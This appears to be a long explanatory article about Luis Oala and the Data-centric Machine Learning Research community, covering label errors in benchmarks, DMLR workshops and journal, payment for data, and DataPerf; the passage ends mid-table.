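# Luis Oala and the Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR) community

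## Data-centric machine learning and how Oala came to it

Data-centric machine learning research studies the data used to build and test machine learning models, including how people collect, clean and document it and turn it into benchmarks. Researchers improve or examine the data, and hold the model fixed or treat it as secondary. Since 2023 an open group named Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR) has run workshops on the subject at the main machine learning conferences, and a journal has the same name. Luis Oala, a machine learning researcher who previously worked on auditing medical AI, helped organise two of the workshops and was first author of the community's 38-author editorial.

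### Labels, test sets and benchmarks

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. To build a model that names the animal in a photograph, developers collect many photographs and label each with the answer they believe is right, such as "tiger". The examples the model learns from are called the training set. Developers keep a second collection, the test set, out of training and use it to measure the finished model's accuracy, which is the percentage of its answers that match the labels. A benchmark is a fixed task, with data and a scoring rule, that many teams use to compare their methods.

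Most machine learning research keeps the dataset fixed and changes the model. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) surveys the opposite approach. It cites a competition by the computer scientist Andrew Ng and colleagues in which entrants could change only the dataset, so any gain had to come from the data. Its other main example is GPT-3. According to the survey, GPT-3 has nearly the same architecture as its predecessor GPT-2 and owes much to a larger and better collection of text, but it also has many more parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The survey treats improving the data and improving the model as complementary.

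Bad labels in a training set tend to produce a worse model, which a sound test set will reveal, but bad labels in a test set spoil the measurement itself. In an invented example, model A gets 900 of 1,000 test items right by the published labels, and model B gets 890. Reviewers then find that 40 of the labels are wrong.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the 960 soundly labelled items | 870 | 880 |
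| Answers matching the wrong label on the other 40 | 30 | 10 |
| **Published score** | **900** | **890** |
| Answers matching the corrected label on those 40 | 5 | 25 |
| **Corrected score** | **875** | **905** |

When the labels are corrected, A loses 30 points and gains 5, while B loses 10 and gains 25, so A's lead of 10 becomes a deficit of 30. The 4% error rate alone does not cause this reversal. If each model had matched 20 of the wrong labels and 15 of the corrected ones, with the same published scores, both would have lost 5 points and A would still lead by 10. Wrong labels change the order of two models only when the advantage they give one over the other is larger than the gap between their scores.

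### Label errors in published test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to choose which items people should check. Their method, confident learning, takes a model's predicted probabilities for items outside its training data and estimates a table Q, where Q(i, j) is the share of items that have label i and belong to class j. Correctly labelled items lie on the diagonal, so the estimated error rate is ρ = 1 − Σ Q(i, i). The method then flags the ρn items, out of n, with the lowest margin, which is the probability of the given label minus that of the most likely other label. Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk looked at each flagged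 item, or at each item in a sample of them for the two largest datasets. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five saw the given label in it.

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. At least 3.3% of items across the ten datasets had errors, ranging from 15 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in MNIST to an estimated 10% of the 50 million sketches in QuickDraw. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is the standard benchmark for computer vision, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, or about 6%. Experts who examined a sample of the unflagged ImageNet images found fault with 16% of the labels, so Northcutt and colleagues put the true error rate closer to 20%.

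The evidence that these errors destabilise benchmarks, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. Re-scoring 34 existing ImageNet models on the corrected test set left their ranking largely unchanged. The reversals appeared when the models were scored on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues also simulated noisier test sets by discarding correctly labelled images at random. They found that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 once correctable errors made up about 9% of the test set, compared with 2.9% in the real one. They suggest that larger models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. The selection of the images may also explain part of the effect. A ResNet-50 flagged the images and proposed the corrections, and an image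 entered this subset only if most workers accepted the proposal, which gave an advantage to models that make similar predictions.

Five years later, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch, using seven trained annotators instead of anonymous crowd workers. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects of more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Their error rate is lower than the earlier estimate of 20% partly because they count a label as wrong only if it is not among the image's valid labels, whereas more than half of the faults that the 2021 experts found in unflagged images were cases where two labels both applied. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance but could not, because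 the annotators kept finding cases that required changes to the rules.

Benchmark builders often make a test harder by keeping only the items that strong models fail. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the label is wrong, and Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how much this screening raises the share of wrong labels. The share among the images that survive a screen is θ = πc/f, where π is the share of wrong labels before screening, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f is the share of all images that survive. On ImageNet, π is 11.1%. In the main test, all 66 conventionally trained classifiers failed on the same 3.8% of images, and 61% of these had a wrong label. By the formula, about 21% of the wrongly labelled images survived, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. In ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark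 built with this kind of screen, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Even so, scoring these images against corrected answers changed the best model's accuracy by only one point and moved the top ten models by at most two places.

Tests of language models have the same problem, and the remaining errors are often caused by faulty questions. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on three other benchmarks, the share of bad questions was larger than the share of errors reported for frontier models. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward, though only about 5% of the questions were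 invalid. When the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, a few bad questions can account for most of the difference between their scores.

Truong and colleagues also offer a way to find such questions. If a test measures one ability, models that score well overall should do better on each item than models that score badly. An item is suspect if the reverse is true. Human experts reviewed the items flagged this way in nine benchmarks and found real flaws in up to 84% of them. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) applied a related test to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item they compared two curves, one in which stronger models are more likely to give the official answer and one in which they are less likely. A language model weighing the opinions of other models, rather than a human panel, judged that 95% of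 the 200 items that best fitted the second curve were mislabelled. Some of the errors came from older datasets, such as mistakes in GSM8K that were carried over unchanged into benchmarks built from it.

Questions written by experts also contain errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic problems. They passed 668 without change, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the reference explanation, which does not affect the score. On the revised benchmark, accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and the ranking of models in their main comparison did not change. A separate review, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), found that 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

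Cleaning a benchmark once may not be enough. Engineers had already reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults, such as a test that requires a function name not given in the task. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the problems were chosen for review after a model had failed them, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty. OpenAI also found that frontier models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

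### The community before 2023

In the same year as the label-error study, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues published an interview study on "data cascades", their term for problems that start with neglected data and surface later. Zha and colleagues give lower accuracy and persistent bias as typical results. Interviews can show how practitioners experience such problems and what they think causes them, but not how much the neglect reduces accuracy. The study's lasting contribution to the debate was its diagnosis of incentives, in a phrase that Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023) repeat in *DMLR*, the community's editorial: "everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work".

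Research incentives depend heavily on where people can publish, which in machine learning means a few large conferences. In 2021 Joaquin Vanschoren, Serena Yeung and Maria Xenochristou set up a Datasets and Benchmarks track at NeurIPS, one of the largest. Researchers could then submit a new dataset as a contribution in its own right. NeurIPS also hosted a workshop on data-centric AI that year. Another group formed around DataPerf, a project to benchmark datasets and data-handling methods, and held a workshop in 2022 at ICML, also a leading conference.

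According to the editorial, the first DMLR workshop, in July 2023, brought together several activities, including the NeurIPS workshop, DataPerf, a research retreat called Asilomar Datasets 2030, and LAION, a collective that assembles open datasets. Some of the same people were involved too, including Northcutt and Vanschoren, who both co-wrote the editorial.

### From auditing to data

Oala came to data-centric machine learning through AI auditing. He was a doctoral researcher in Wojciech Samek's department of artificial intelligence at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) in Berlin. In 2021, he wrote on his website that his research there aimed to develop methods, standards and software for auditing AI, so that people can rely on it in fields such as medicine. An audit here is a systematic check of whether a model works well enough for its intended use and, if not, how it fails.

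Much of this work took place in a focus group on AI for health run by two United Nations agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Health Organization (WHO). Oala co-chaired a team in the group, with more than 30 contributors, that worked on ways to assess data and AI systems. In August 2021 he reported the start of a second round of trial audits. He was also co-organising that year's Machine Learning for Health symposium and guest-editing a journal collection on algorithm auditing and quality control.

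The same month, he announced Lens to Logit, a project on what he calls camera hardware drift, which shows most clearly how his work moved from auditing to data. In medical imaging, a sensor records light, software turns the recording into a picture, and a model classifies the picture. If a hospital changes its camera or software, the same tissue yields different pixel values, and a model that passed its audit may begin to fail even though the model itself hasn't changed. An auditor who looks only at the model will miss the cause. The project's code, which Oala features on his GitHub profile, combines raw sensor data with an explicit model of the image processing. Researchers can use it to vary the processing while keeping the classifier fixed, and see which changes make the classifier fail.

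Oala worked on both auditing and data from the start. The bibliography dblp lists his paper *ML4H Auditing: From Paper to Practice* under 2020, along with a paper on measuring how far two datasets differ when only part of the data has labels. The balance later shifted toward data. A long article on auditing in health appeared in 2021, and the work on dataset drift in optical images followed as a preprint in 2022 and a journal article in 2023.

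By then Oala was working in industry. The 2023 editorial lists his affiliation as Dotphoton, an image-data company. By April 2024 his website described him as its head of machine learning, while still listing the doctorate at Fraunhofer HHI. His GitHub profile gave the same job title in November 2025. Neither page listed a position at Brickroad, another company, so a later move there is unconfirmed.

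## What the conference records show about his workshop roles

Machine learning conferences set aside a day or two for workshops, which are smaller meetings on one subject with invited talks, panels and posters. Organisers propose a workshop and, if the conference accepts it, choose the speakers and papers and run the day. Workshop chairs are officers of the conference who decide which proposals to accept. Oala was an organiser of two of the three DMLR workshops held in 2023 and 2024. The other was at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where he was a workshop chair for the whole conference and is therefore easily mistaken for an organiser of the DMLR workshop.

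| Workshop | Date and place | Theme | Listed organisers | Oala's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMLR at ICML 2023 | 29 July 2023, Honolulu | Data-centric research in general | 16 | Organiser, reviewer and co-author of a poster |
| DMLR at ICLR 2024 | 11 May 2024, Vienna | Data for science | 17 | Not an organiser; one of five workshop chairs of the conference |
| DMLR at ICML 2024 | 27 July 2024, Vienna | Datasets for foundation models | 19 | Organiser |

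### ICML 2023

In their editorial, Oala and colleagues call the Honolulu meeting the "inaugural" DMLR workshop, counting from the first workshop held under that name. The description on ICML's *DMLR Workshop* page calls it the "third edition", which includes the 2021 NeurIPS workshop and the 2022 DataPerf workshop in the count. The organisers of the next two workshops followed the longer count, advertising them as the fourth and fifth.

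The organisers defined the subject broadly, to include datasets, benchmarks, tools, governance and basic research on how to acquire data and judge its quality. Andrew Ng, Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge and Isabelle Guyon of Google gave the keynotes. Guyon spoke about automating more of the work on data, such as searching for and preparing it. In the shorter talks, Peter Mattson presented DataPerf and the dataset format Croissant, Olga Russakovsky and Vikram Ramaswamy discussed social bias in image datasets, and Dina Machuve described data collection for agriculture in East Africa. Masashi Sugiyama covered distribution shift, in which the data a model processes in use differs from its training data. Oala's camera-drift project deals with one cause of this problem.

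More than 100 posters followed. Three presented methods for finding errors in kinds of data that the 2021 label-error study had not covered: object detection, image segmentation and numerical data. Jonas Mueller, who co-wrote that study, was an author of all three. Others presented new datasets, including a 689-gigabyte collection of legal texts and a speech dataset in 77 languages, or methods for choosing training data, such as how to mix text from different sources for a language model. Not every poster was strictly about data. One, for example, compared two training methods to test whether pre-training is really better than meta-learning.

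Oala is eleventh on the list of 16 organisers. He was also on the programme committee, the nearly 80 people who reviewed the submissions, and he co-wrote a poster about identifying crop disease in Ghana. Seven of the organisers were on the committee, at least six had posters, and Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, also had all three roles. Among the other organisers, Praveen Paritosh opened the day and Ce Zhang announced the new journal. The schedule does not list Oala as a speaker or panellist.

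### ICLR 2024

The next DMLR workshop was subtitled "Harnessing Momentum for Science". On its website, DMLR gave the vast datasets of CERN and NASA as examples of what scientists have to manage. It asked for work on privacy, bias and how experts in each science should help prepare data. According to the call for papers, there would be a mix of established, mid-career and early-career speakers.

According to the DMLR workshop call, authors could submit research papers of up to eight pages, including position papers, or extended abstracts of up to two pages. The abstracts were for preliminary results, controversial findings and work already submitted or published elsewhere. The organisers planned to invite a few exceptional papers to the DMLR journal rather than publish proceedings. Authors whose work related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals could also present it on AI for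 Good, an ITU platform. The ITU had co-run the focus group on AI for health.

The call also required anyone who submitted a new dataset to let reviewers view and download it. The organisers "strongly encourage[d]" authors to attach a data card and a datasheet, two forms of dataset documentation. In a datasheet, authors answer set questions about why and how they built a dataset, what it contains and what it is suitable for. A data card gives similar information in a shorter form. The organisers also encouraged authors to add a statement of up to a page, outside the page limit, on what they had done to make their results reproducible. A paper could still be accepted without any dataset documentation, and how many authors supplied it is unknown.

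ICLR's *Organizing Committee* page lists Oala as a workshop chair of the conference, with Mercy Asiedu, Stephanie Muller, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse and Aisha Walcott-Bryant. He is not among the 17 organisers listed in the call and on the page for ICLR's *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)* workshop.

The DMLR workshop was one of 20 accepted at ICLR 2024, as was a separate workshop on data problems for foundation models. In *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*, the chairs, Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), report that they received 103 proposals and had rooms for 20. They accepted about a fifth of proposals, down from about half for ICLR 2023, when Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues (2022) accepted 26 of 51 (*Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*). The 2024 chairs wrote that they relied "first and foremost" on the reviewers' rankings. They then tried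 to balance theory, applications and multidisciplinary work, and looked for diversity among organisers and speakers.

ICLR's conflict-of-interest rules probably explain why Oala was not on the DMLR team. *ICLR 2021 Guidance for Workshop Proposals* (Finn and Koyejo) bars workshop chairs from organising any ICLR workshop or giving an invited talk at one, though they may submit papers and give contributed talks. *Guidance for ICLR Workshop Proposals 2025* (Dieng, Oala and colleagues) repeats the rule in the same words. ICLR's 2024 call for workshops refers applicants to that year's guidance for the definition of a conflict of interest. Since the wording was the same in 2021 and 2025, the 2024 rule was very likely the same too.

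Both sets of guidance also bar chairs from reviewing a proposal, or influencing the decision on it, if they share an employer with any of its organisers. If this rule applied in 2024, the two chairs from Google Research, Walcott-Bryant and Asiedu, had to stay out of the decision on the DMLR workshop, because one of its organisers, Alicia Parrish, worked at Google. The rule would not have excluded Oala, because none of the organisers whose employers the editorial gives worked at Dotphoton. Seven of the 17 organisers wrote the editorial with him, but the rule does not cover co-authors. It is not known whether he took part in the decision, and there is no evidence that he influenced it.

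### ICML 2024

Two months later, in July, Oala was again an organiser of a workshop, this time on datasets for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In the call for papers, *Data-Centric Machine Learning Research Workshop at ICML 2024*, Fatimah Z (2024) described it as a joint meeting of the DMLR, AI for Good and DataComp communities. DataComp is a benchmark for selecting training data. The organisers wanted papers on building large datasets from uncurated material, using models to help with that work, and measuring quality in collections too big for people to read. They also invited submissions to DataComp, DataPerf and Dynabench, a platform on which people collect new test data over time.

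Most of the submission rules were the same as in May. Extended abstracts could now run to four pages, and the organisers strongly encouraged authors to submit their code. Authors still had to give reviewers access to any new dataset. Both calls allowed language models as writing aids but not as authors.

The page for ICML's *Data-centric Machine Learning Research (DMLR)* workshop names three invited speakers: Aditi Raghunathan, Stella Biderman and Lucas Beyer. It also lists about 70 posters, which reflect the change of theme. Several were about choosing or weighting text for language models. One examined whether models inevitably get worse when trained on earlier models' output, and another described new test sets built to check whether published benchmark scores were inflated. Oala was not an author of any of them.

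He is thirteenth on the list of 19 organisers. Five of the 16 organisers of the Honolulu workshop returned for this one: Lilith Bat-Leah, Rotem Dror, Nezihe Merve Gürel, Ludwig Schmidt and Oala.

### After July 2024

It is unconfirmed whether a workshop under the DMLR name took place in 2025 or 2026. Workshops on the same subject continued under other names. DATA-FM held its *2nd Workshop on Navigating and Addressing Data Problems for Foundation Models* at ICLR in April 2025. ICLR had accepted the first edition in 2024, along with a DMLR workshop. In July 2025, ICML hosted DataWorld, a workshop about which data-centric methods transfer between fields or types of data. Neither workshop used the DMLR name, and a shared subject is not enough to count them as its successors.

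The term also reached the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, where the call for the Datasets and Benchmarks track welcomed "all work on data-centric machine learning research (DMLR)" that enables or speeds up machine learning research.

Oala was a workshop chair at ICLR again in 2025, so he could not have organised the DATA-FM workshop or given an invited talk there. Any part he had in DataWorld is unconfirmed. Sui, Alquier and colleagues report in *Workshops at ICLR 2025* that the chairs received 122 proposals and accepted 40, twice as many as in 2024, after extending the workshops from one day to two. They gave every proposal at least three reviews and released the reviews to the applicants. The announcement credits these changes to the five chairs together, so none can be attributed to Oala in particular.

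Oala was not a chair in 2026, when ICLR accepted 40 of 135 workshop proposals (ICLR, 2026). *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* (Araujo, Dieng and colleagues) kept the rules on conflicts of interest and added a limit of eight organisers per workshop. Each of the three DMLR teams had at least 16 organisers.

### What organiser lists leave out

With teams of this size, being listed as an organiser is weak evidence of how much someone did. The undated *Workshop organization guide* warns that lead organisers do the most work and bear final responsibility, and advises them to pick colleagues who will help. None of the DMLR lists marks a lead organiser or gives anyone's tasks. The lists may also mix very different jobs, because ICLR counts advisers and student volunteers towards its limit of eight organisers.

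The order of names does not show who did more of the work either. Oala is listed eleventh in 2023 and thirteenth in 2024, but the order can change from one page to another. Paritosh is fourth among the organisers in the call for the ICLR 2024 workshop and thirteenth on the conference's page for it. The conference's five workshop chairs are listed alphabetically on the committee page and in a different order in their announcement.

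The three lists name 39 different people, of whom 12, including Oala, helped organise more than one workshop. Bat-Leah is the only person on all three, though Oala very likely could not have been on the ICLR list while he was a chair. Returning to a team suggests continued commitment, but the lists do not show who wrote the proposals, raised money, invited the speakers or assigned the reviews. The proposals might not show this either, since the 2025 guidance required biographies of the organisers and an account of the team's experience, but not a division of labour.

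## What the journal and the editorial set out to change

The founders of the DMLR journal wanted work on data to have an established journal, because a paper in one counts for more than a poster at a one-day workshop. The editorial in the journal's first volume argues more broadly for studying and sharing data.

### Four reasons for a new journal

In an undated announcement, DMLR's founding editors gave four reasons for starting the journal. First, there were too few places to publish. The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track took papers once a year and accepted 36.46% of them in 2022, and rejected papers could not be resubmitted there for a year. The editors thought this made it especially hard to draw students into the field. Second, they wanted to do for data what the Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR) does for algorithms, by publishing long, detailed papers after journal-style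 review. Third, they wanted to publish research on how to make good datasets and benchmarks, as well as the datasets and benchmarks themselves. Fourth, they wanted to run special issues on narrower topics.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence of a shortage. It does not show how many rejected papers deserved publication, and their authors could have submitted them elsewhere. Still, a journal that takes submissions all year removes the wait.

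Besides datasets and benchmarks, the journal's scope includes algorithms for cleaning data, prompt design, competition design, ethical studies, and audits that find serious problems in existing datasets. Studies of label errors in ImageNet, for example, would fit.

### How the journal reviews papers

DMLR's submission rules and DMLR's instructions to action editors, who each handle individual papers, describe the following process:

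1. Authors submit the paper through OpenReview, a peer-review website, and declare any conflicts of interest.
2. Within two weeks, the editors-in-chief screen the paper and assign an action editor.
3. The action editor has a week to check the paper's scope, format, ethics and basic quality, and then either rejects it or recruits three reviewers.
4. The reviewers have about four weeks, or longer if the paper is long.
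5. The authors have two weeks to reply and revise, and the reviewers and action editor then have a week for discussion.
6. The action editor has a week to accept the paper, accept it with minor revisions or reject it. Authors may revise a rejected paper and submit it as a new one.

These deadlines add up to 11 weeks, but the journal tells authors to expect a decision in four to six months, or up to ten months in exceptional cases. Even six months is half the time between rounds of the NeurIPS track.

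Reviewers know who the authors are, but authors do not know who the reviewers are. According to DMLR's home page, this is because data work often involves hosting the data, which authors usually cannot do anonymously. A reviewer who opens a dataset will probably see whose it is. The drawback is that a reviewer may go easier on a well-known group.

The journal's pages are inconsistent about which submissions the public can see. According to the instructions to action editors, a submission becomes public once it passes the first check, but according to the home page, only accepted submissions do. If the home page is correct, outsiders cannot learn from the reviews of rejected papers.

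The journal is stricter about documentation than the 2024 workshops, where it was optional. Anyone who submits a new dataset must document it and its intended uses, let reviewers download it, accept responsibility for any violation of rights, and provide a plan for hosting, licensing and maintenance. All authors must discuss how their work might benefit and harm society. The journal charges no fees and sets no page limit.

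### Oala's part in the launch

No known record shows that Oala helped found or run the journal, or sat on its editorial, advisory or review boards. The announcement names Newsha Ardalani, Isabelle Guyon, Neil Lawrence, Joaquin Vanschoren and Ce Zhang as the five editors-in-chief. Nezihe Merve Gürel was executive editor and later became the sixth editor-in-chief. Oala's website does not mention the journal, but its news section ends in 2021, before the journal existed.

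Oala helped organise the Honolulu workshop, where Zhang presented the journal, and was first author of the editorial, which invites readers to write, edit and review for it. His co-authors included four of the six editors-in-chief, but not Hongyang Zhang, the editor who handled the paper. The editorial took six months from submission in November 2023 to publication in May 2024, in line with the journal's estimate.

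### The editorial's argument

Oala and 37 co-authors divide machine learning work into two phases. In one, researchers design an algorithm and "throw data at it". In the other, they go back to the data to learn how to design a better algorithm, because they often have to study the data by hand before an algorithm can learn automatically. The authors use "data-centric" for the methods, infrastructure and communities concerned with the second phase. They draw this distinction to answer an objection they raise at the start, that the name seems redundant because machine learning has always meant using algorithms to extract models from data.

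The reply justifies the name, since a field can depend on data without studying it much. But its definition of data-centric work is loose enough to include examining data in order to redesign a model, which the stricter definition excludes because it treats the model as fixed or secondary.

The authors compare two sets of citations to suggest that work on data earns less credit. In the early 1990s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected handwriting samples on forms and digitised them. Others later turned this material into the MNIST dataset. By October 2023 the original NIST publications had fewer than 150 citations combined, while the 1998 paper on LeNet, a neural network for reading handwriting, had about 60,000. Researchers often cite the LeNet paper as the source of MNIST, though it did not cite the NIST work.

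The gap is at least 400 to one, but much of it has other explanations. Many people cite the LeNet paper for its network, and those who turned the raw samples into a usable benchmark also worked on data. The editorial acknowledges that ImageNet and CIFAR, another image collection, brought their creators wide recognition. The comparison shows that a dataset's first collectors can be left out of citations, but it does not show that this slows research. The editorial says only that "one can wonder" about the incentives.

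They also argue that the available data has shaped which algorithms people invent. Early work on tables encouraged decision trees, while images and text led to convolutional networks and transformers. In the 2010s, such advances usually relied on open datasets, but the training data for frontier models such as OpenAI's has become so valuable that developers routinely keep it private. They name LAION, Common Crawl and EleutherAI as groups that still share data openly. The trend toward private data gives the strongest support to their call for public datasets, because outside researchers cannot check or improve data they cannot see.

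Their main technical proposal is "living datasets", with Croissant, DataPerf and Dynabench as early examples. People would maintain these datasets much as programmers maintain open-source software, correcting and extending the data with detailed metadata and measures of quality to guide them. The idea suits training data better than benchmarks, because old and new scores are no longer comparable when a test set changes. Benchmark maintainers would need to keep fixed, numbered versions and retest older models.

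They also want public datasets to have clear licences and "shared, equitable ownership". They raise the option of a data trust, a legal and organisational arrangement for controlling access to data under agreed rules, and suggest that people might create and share more data if such rules protected private information and intellectual property. They mention traffic data in Delhi, European Union data spaces and a Swiss health data platform as places to test the idea, but report no results and say only that such models "may warrant reconsideration".

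These views are best attributed to all 38 authors, because the text does not separate Oala's opinions from those of the others and the copyright belongs to "The DMLR Community".

### What the journal has published

The DMLR journal opened for submissions in October 2023. Its first volume contains 22 papers, all from 2024. By April 2026, its second volume had 18, five from 2024 and 13 from 2025. Output therefore fell by about half, from 27 papers in 2024 to 13 in 2025. The number of submissions is unknown, so it is unclear whether the journal received fewer papers or accepted a smaller share.

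Sorting the 40 papers by their main contribution gives the following picture, although several could fit in more than one row.

| Main contribution | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, benchmark or benchmark comparison | 16 | 10 |
| Method for selecting, cleaning or analysing data, or for repairing the effects of bad data | 6 | 1 |
| Interviews, audits, guides, opinion and other studies | 5 | 2 |
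| **Total** | **27** | **13** |

About two-thirds of the papers present datasets or benchmarks, which researchers could already publish at NeurIPS. Many are designed for a particular science. For example, John Park and colleagues assembled about a million images of dried plants from 15,501 species, with labels checked by experts.

The remaining third is closer to the founders' third aim. Vasu Sharma and colleagues devised a text-quality score and used it to remove 40% of a training dataset. Language models then trained 42% faster, and their average accuracy on 14 tasks rose by 0.9 percentage points. Will Orr and Kate Crawford interviewed 18 dataset creators about responsible practice. Sasha Luccioni and Crawford examined old and new versions of ImageNet and found duplicates, dehumanising content and a lack of consent from the people shown.

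The journal's editors-in-chief co-wrote four of its 40 papers, including three of the 13 from 2025. Oala's only paper in the two volumes is the editorial.

In August 2026 the latest news on the journal's home page was from July 2024, and its International Standard Serial Number (ISSN), which libraries use to identify periodicals, was still pending. The journal kept publishing papers throughout the year after that news, but by April 2026 its second volume had no papers from that year, and it is unconfirmed whether a third volume exists.

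### Oala's later work on paying for data

A 2025 paper in the journal, by Lingjiao Chen and colleagues, found that data marketplaces lacked transparent prices and detailed information about what they sold. Two of those colleagues, Ruoxi Jia and Feiyang Kang, also worked with Oala on *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2025), which argues that the people who create data receive too little of the money it earns. It was published in the NeurIPS position paper track, with Jia and Oala as equal first authors. None of the other five authors worked on the editorial, so the paper does not represent the DMLR community's views. It is Oala's only known publication from 2025 or 2026 on payment for data.

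Jia and colleagues collected 73 publicly reported deals in which companies obtained data for AI. Only 16 had a known price, and those prices totaled at least $677.3 million. Six deals included a share of revenue for the data's creators, but only one of those amounts, $2,500, was public. Jia and colleagues conclude that documented royalties round to zero.

Some payments to creators may be undocumented. The payments in the other five revenue-sharing deals are unknown, and 57 of the 73 deals have no public price. Creators may also have been paid in ways other than royalties. News deals are the largest category, with 26, and a publisher may already have paid its journalists a salary. The evidence that creators went unpaid is stronger for volunteers. Reddit reportedly earned $203 million from data licences by early 2024 and passed none of it on to the users who wrote the posts.

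The authors blame three problems that reinforce one another. Records of who made the data often disappear when others copy it, which weakens the creators' bargaining position. Creators then tend to get a single payment or none, which leaves them with no further stake in their data and little reason to keep good records of it. The authors predict that the supply of good data will shrink if creators remain excluded, but they do not measure a decline.

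As a remedy, they propose a data exchange with three parts. To match datasets to tasks, the exchange would train small models on samples and use the results to predict how much each dataset would help a full-sized model. It would automatically record where data came from and how developers used it. Prices would depend on the predicted improvement, and contributors would share the proceeds.

The suggested division draws on Shapley values, a method from game theory. A contributor's share is proportional to the average improvement it adds across all the orders in which the contributors could join. In an invented example, dataset A alone raises a model's accuracy by 4 points, B alone by 2, and the two together by 10. A adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 6. B adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. If the developer pays $100,000, A gets $60,000 and B gets $40,000.

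The same arithmetic is bad for people whose data is easy to replace. If any one of a thousand similar datasets would give the same improvement, and the others add nothing to it, each gets a thousandth of the payment. A developer could also buy only the cheapest one. The authors reply that contributors could form unions for particular tasks, set minimum standards and bargain together, and that data that looks redundant may be valuable in combination. They concede that prices for truly interchangeable data could still collapse. They have no working system or pilot, and they warn that their sample leans towards large, English-language and American deals.

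Some deals have changed since the first wave of licences. According to Quartz (2026), publishers now receive payments when AI systems retrieve their content, and revenue sharing is becoming more common. Reddit has discussed prices that would rise as its data became more valuable to AI answers. These arrangements address the problem of one-off payments, but money paid to a publisher or platform does not necessarily reach the writer. In August 2026, Verb launched a marketplace where consumers can sell their personal data directly (Axios, *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*, 2026).

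Other researchers have proposed different remedies. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, want journalists, researchers and other small producers to appoint representatives to negotiate for them. This would strengthen their position even before there is a reliable way to price each dataset. A 2026 position paper at ICML, *Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems*, ties payment to how much the data contributes when a model produces an answer, whereas Jia and colleagues' exchange would estimate the data's value before the developer buys it.

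Oala has a commercial interest in the subject. The paper confirms that he is affiliated with Brickroad, but not what his job is or when he started. Brickroad finds data for AI labs, according to *The Brickroad Episode*, a podcast interview with its co-founder Freeman Lewin recorded in April 2026. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Lewin for discussions and for helping to check the list of deals, but don't mention his role at the company. They also argue that their proposal would create business for companies that build data exchanges, which could include Brickroad. Readers can check the deals against public sources, but the case for a market as the remedy depends more on the authors' judgement.

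## What the benchmarks, dataset formats and case studies found

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, hosts DataPerf, Croissant and Dynabench, which the editorial lists as early examples of living datasets. Oala helped create Croissant and co-wrote a study of crop disease in Ghana that follows one dataset from collection to use.

### DataPerf: same model, different data

DataPerf reverses the usual benchmark by having entrants use the same model and compete by changing the data it learns from. The organisers also fix the training settings and the scoring rule, so any difference between two scores comes from the data. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) sets out the design. Oala is not one of its authors, but 15 of them wrote the editorial with him.

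Andrew Ng's data-centric competition was a trial run. Entrants received images of Roman numerals and raised a fixed model's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. The best entries used automated methods to select images and add altered copies of them, although the organisers had expected entrants to find and correct wrong labels.

MLCommons (2023) ran DataPerf's first round from 30 March to 26 May 2023. The launch announcement, Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking*, lists four challenges, and Mazumder and colleagues add a fifth, Adversarial Nibbler. In the table, F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it detects.

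| Challenge | What entrants submitted | Baseline | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
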